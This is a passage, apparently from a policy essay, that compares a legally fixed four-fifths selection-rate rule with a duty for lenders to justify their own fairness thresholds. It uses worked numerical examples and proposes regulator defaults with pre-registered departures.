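A number set by law is easy to check and to compare between companies. It also stops a lender from defending a ratio of 0.5 as "appropriate". But the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it requires a version of demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor of repayment can violate. If 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay, a perfect predictor would have a ratio of 0.78, below the required 0.8.

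The ratio can also miss the harm that the lender's own requirement is meant to prevent. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay. The lender approves all 900 in the first group but only 800 of the 900 in the second, and refuses everyone else. The ratio is 0.89, which passes comfortably, although the lender has wrongly refused 11% of good borrowers in the second group and none in the first.

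A duty to justify one's own threshold avoids both mistakes, because the lender can choose equal opportunity and set a tolerance that suits loans. But the lender has an interest in choosing a measure on which it does well. New York's experience suggests that companies with such discretion will rarely use it against their own interests, though this evidence is only indirect, because employers there decide whether the law covers them rather than what counts as a pass.

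A regulator could combine the two by setting a default measure and limit for each use, such as a three-point gap in wrongly refused loans. A lender could depart from the default if it published its reasons and committed to its alternative before testing. The lender would have to justify its choice, but products would not all have to meet the same definition of fairness. As in the lender's own requirements, the limit should apply to the end of a confidence interval. Small lenders might then have to pool their results to have enough data, but the pooled figures might describe other lenders' customers better than their own.
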